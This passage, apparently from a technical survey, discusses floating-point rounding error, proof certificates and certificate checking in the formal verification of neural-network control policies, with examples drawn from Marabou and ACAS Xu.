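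A verifier can allow for rounding by refuting r ≥ t − ε instead of r ≥ t, where ε is at least as large as any possible rounding error in r − t. Standard error analysis bounds the rounding error in a sum of n products, whatever the order of addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, the bound is about n × 2^−24 times the sum of the products' absolute values. For 64 products whose absolute values add up to 100, this is about 0.0004. The verifier must also add the errors carried over from earlier layers.

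Jia and Rinard warn against choosing a small ε that seems sufficient. They consider it extremely hard to find a tight limit that is valid for both the verifier and the running program. Finding one may be easier for a policy with two hidden layers of 64 neurons than for an image classifier, but nobody seems to have tried it in policy predicate abstraction.

They also suggest restricting weights to multiples of one fixed step and activations to multiples of another. If the product of the two steps is more than twice the largest possible implementation error, the program can remove the error by rounding each result to the nearest multiple of that product. The verifier and the policy then compute the same function. But the network's outputs take fewer distinct values, so ties become more likely and the formula has to treat them correctly.

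### Verifying the program itself

Software verifiers analyze the code that computes the network, including the rounding of every operation. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight of these verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. Each program comes with a claim to prove or refute. One claim is that x/(|x| + 1) never decreases as x grows. This is true in exact arithmetic, but the 32-bit program returns 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger x.

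With 15 minutes of processor time per program, the eight software verifiers gave a correct answer 11% of the time on average and a wrong one 3% of the time. Of the programs, 296 involve controllers trained by reinforcement learning to balance a pole, fly in formation or dock a spacecraft. Their networks have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons each. CBMC settled 80 of these 296 programs, and the other seven verifiers settled none. Software verifiers are therefore not yet a practical replacement for the solvers used in policy verification.

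Manino and colleagues also found some evidence that rounding rarely matters in ordinary networks. Part of their collection comes from a network verification competition, where tools had found counterexamples for 208 of the properties. After the team translated the networks into C, all but two of these properties still had at least one working counterexample. The same check isn't possible for properties that the tools had proved, since a proof provides no input to run.

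Ordinary programming errors may be at least as risky as rounding. The 2023 version of ESBMC, one of the eight verifiers, gave 295 wrong answers on this collection. Its developers traced a sharp rise in wrong "safe" verdicts to a faulty implementation of k-induction, which they noticed only when they ran an earlier version of the benchmark.

### Certificates for "no solution"

A single solution is enough to show that a query is satisfiable, but showing that it is unsatisfiable requires a certificate that covers every case. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added such certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*.

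The certificate is a tree that follows the solver's search. Each inner node records a case split, and each leaf contains one multiplier for every linear equation in the query. The checker writes each equation with 0 on the right, multiplies it by its multiplier and adds up the left-hand sides. Any solution would make this total 0, so if the bounds on the variables force it below 0, the leaf has no solution. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints in a leaf have no solution.

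For the query from B to A in the original small system, three equations are enough:

- x − 2 − h1 = 0
- h1 − h2 − r = 0
- 2x − 5 + a − h2 = 0

Here a is the amount by which h2 exceeds its weighted sum, so it is never negative. Reset can win only if r is at least 0.25. After the split into x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3, the certificate has two leaves:

| Leaf | Multipliers | Total | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
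| x ≤ 2 | 1, 1, 0 | x − 2 − h2 − r | 2 − 2 − 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
| x ≥ 3 | 1, 1, −1 | 3 − x − a − r | 3 − 3 − 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |

The first equation also needs justification because h1 equals x − 2 only when the neuron is active. The certificate includes a lemma in which another set of multipliers proves that the weighted sum is never negative in B. A fixed rule about ReLUs then gives the equation.

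The checker first compares the root of the tree with the original query. It then confirms that each split covers both cases of a ReLU and that each lemma follows from a permitted rule, and it recomputes the total at every leaf. These steps require no search or division. The example splits on x rather than on a ReLU, so a verifier that runs branch and bound around Marabou would need a checker that also accepts whole-number splits.

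Isac and colleagues tested the method on 113 ACAS Xu queries to which Marabou had answered "no". The certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves, of which 77, from 16 queries, failed the check. The exact solver cvc5 confirmed the "no" for all 77 leaves, in under 20 seconds each, so Marabou's answers were correct despite the errors in its certificates. Exact solvers are too slow for most whole queries, but they can handle a leaf because the splits above it have already fixed many neurons.

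*PICID* (2025) describes a version of Marabou that writes certificates in Alethe, a proof format for SMT solvers. This version tests each set of multipliers before adding it to the certificate. If the test fails, Marabou marks the case for a numerically stable external solver.

The first checker for Marabou's certificates used floating-point numbers itself. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, wrote one with exact arithmetic in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. They used Imandra to prove that a leaf has no solution if its multipliers pass the test. They have also proved parts of what is needed for the ReLU splits and lemmas, but have not yet proved the whole checker correct. The new checker is more reliable but scales less well.

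A certificate proves only that the formula has no solution, not that the formula handles ties as the program does. Isac and colleagues note that network verifiers currently assume an ideal implementation.

### What certificates cost

Certificates can be very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that their size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. A method that always produced short certificates would imply that NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false.

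In 2025, Isac and colleagues reduced proof size by removing unnecessary lemmas. Marabou records every lemma it derives, including many that no leaf needs. Their method works backwards from each leaf and keeps only the lemmas that its contradiction depends on. It then uses any slack in the contradiction to remove more. For example, if the total at a leaf is at most −2 and would rise to −1 without a lemma, the leaf doesn't need that lemma.

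Across six benchmarks, this made certificates 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by about 30% to 88%, while verification took up to 20% longer. These are the averages for three of the benchmarks, before and after minimization:

| Benchmark | Sets of multipliers per certificate | Verification time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 53,145 | 266 → 288 s | 66 → 8 s |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 163,592 → 51,493 | 87 → 105 s | 14 → 3 s |
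| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.55 → 0.59 s | 0.32 → 0.11 s |

The memory savings were at least as important. Without minimization, 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries ran out of their 16 GB of memory. The version in the table reduced that to 20. With only the first step, which drops lemmas that no leaf depends on, no queries ran out of memory, but 29 reached the five-hour time limit.

Checking is therefore fairly quick, but producing certificates means giving up some of the fastest methods. In 2022, recording certificates added only 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, but the team had switched off the bound methods that couldn't yet produce proofs. Wu and colleagues note that Marabou's proof mode works with only some of its features. In the 2025 tests, the proof-producing version settled at most 151 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of five hours per query on one processor. In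 the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled every ACAS Xu instance in under two minutes each, using a GPU and producing no certificates of this kind. The hardware and the sets of queries differ, but the 20% overhead for minimization can explain only a small part of this gap.

A policy verifier could avoid much of this overhead by using a fast solver during the search and producing certificates only at the end. A safety proof needs certificates only for the transitions missing from the final abstraction. Where interval bounds alone rule out a transition, the checker can simply recompute the bounds in exact arithmetic.

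### Certificates for a whole policy

None of the policy verifications described here has produced a certificate for a whole policy. The closest results concern single queries. Isac and colleagues obtained certificates for all 214 "no" answers about robot navigation controllers and for five of the six true properties in the benchmark on control systems. The navigation controllers have two hidden layers of 16 neurons, like the smallest policies of Vinzent and colleagues. Gokavarapu proposes combining the certificates from all branches of a run into one tree, but only for a single network query.

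For a discrete policy, a complete certificate would list the groups the policy can reach. The checker would confirm that these groups include every start state and no unsafe state, and that no operator the policy picks leads out of them. In the small system, the list contains only B. The two leaves above and the lemma about h1 would cover the only step that involves the network.

Larger policies would need many more certificates. If 10,000 queries were as difficult as the average robot navigation query, producing and checking their certificates would take about two hours, and the certificates would contain about 80 million sets of multipliers. Reusing refutations would reduce this number, because a certificate for a wide group also covers every part of it. Each part has narrower bounds, which cannot raise the largest possible total at any leaf, so the contradiction remains.
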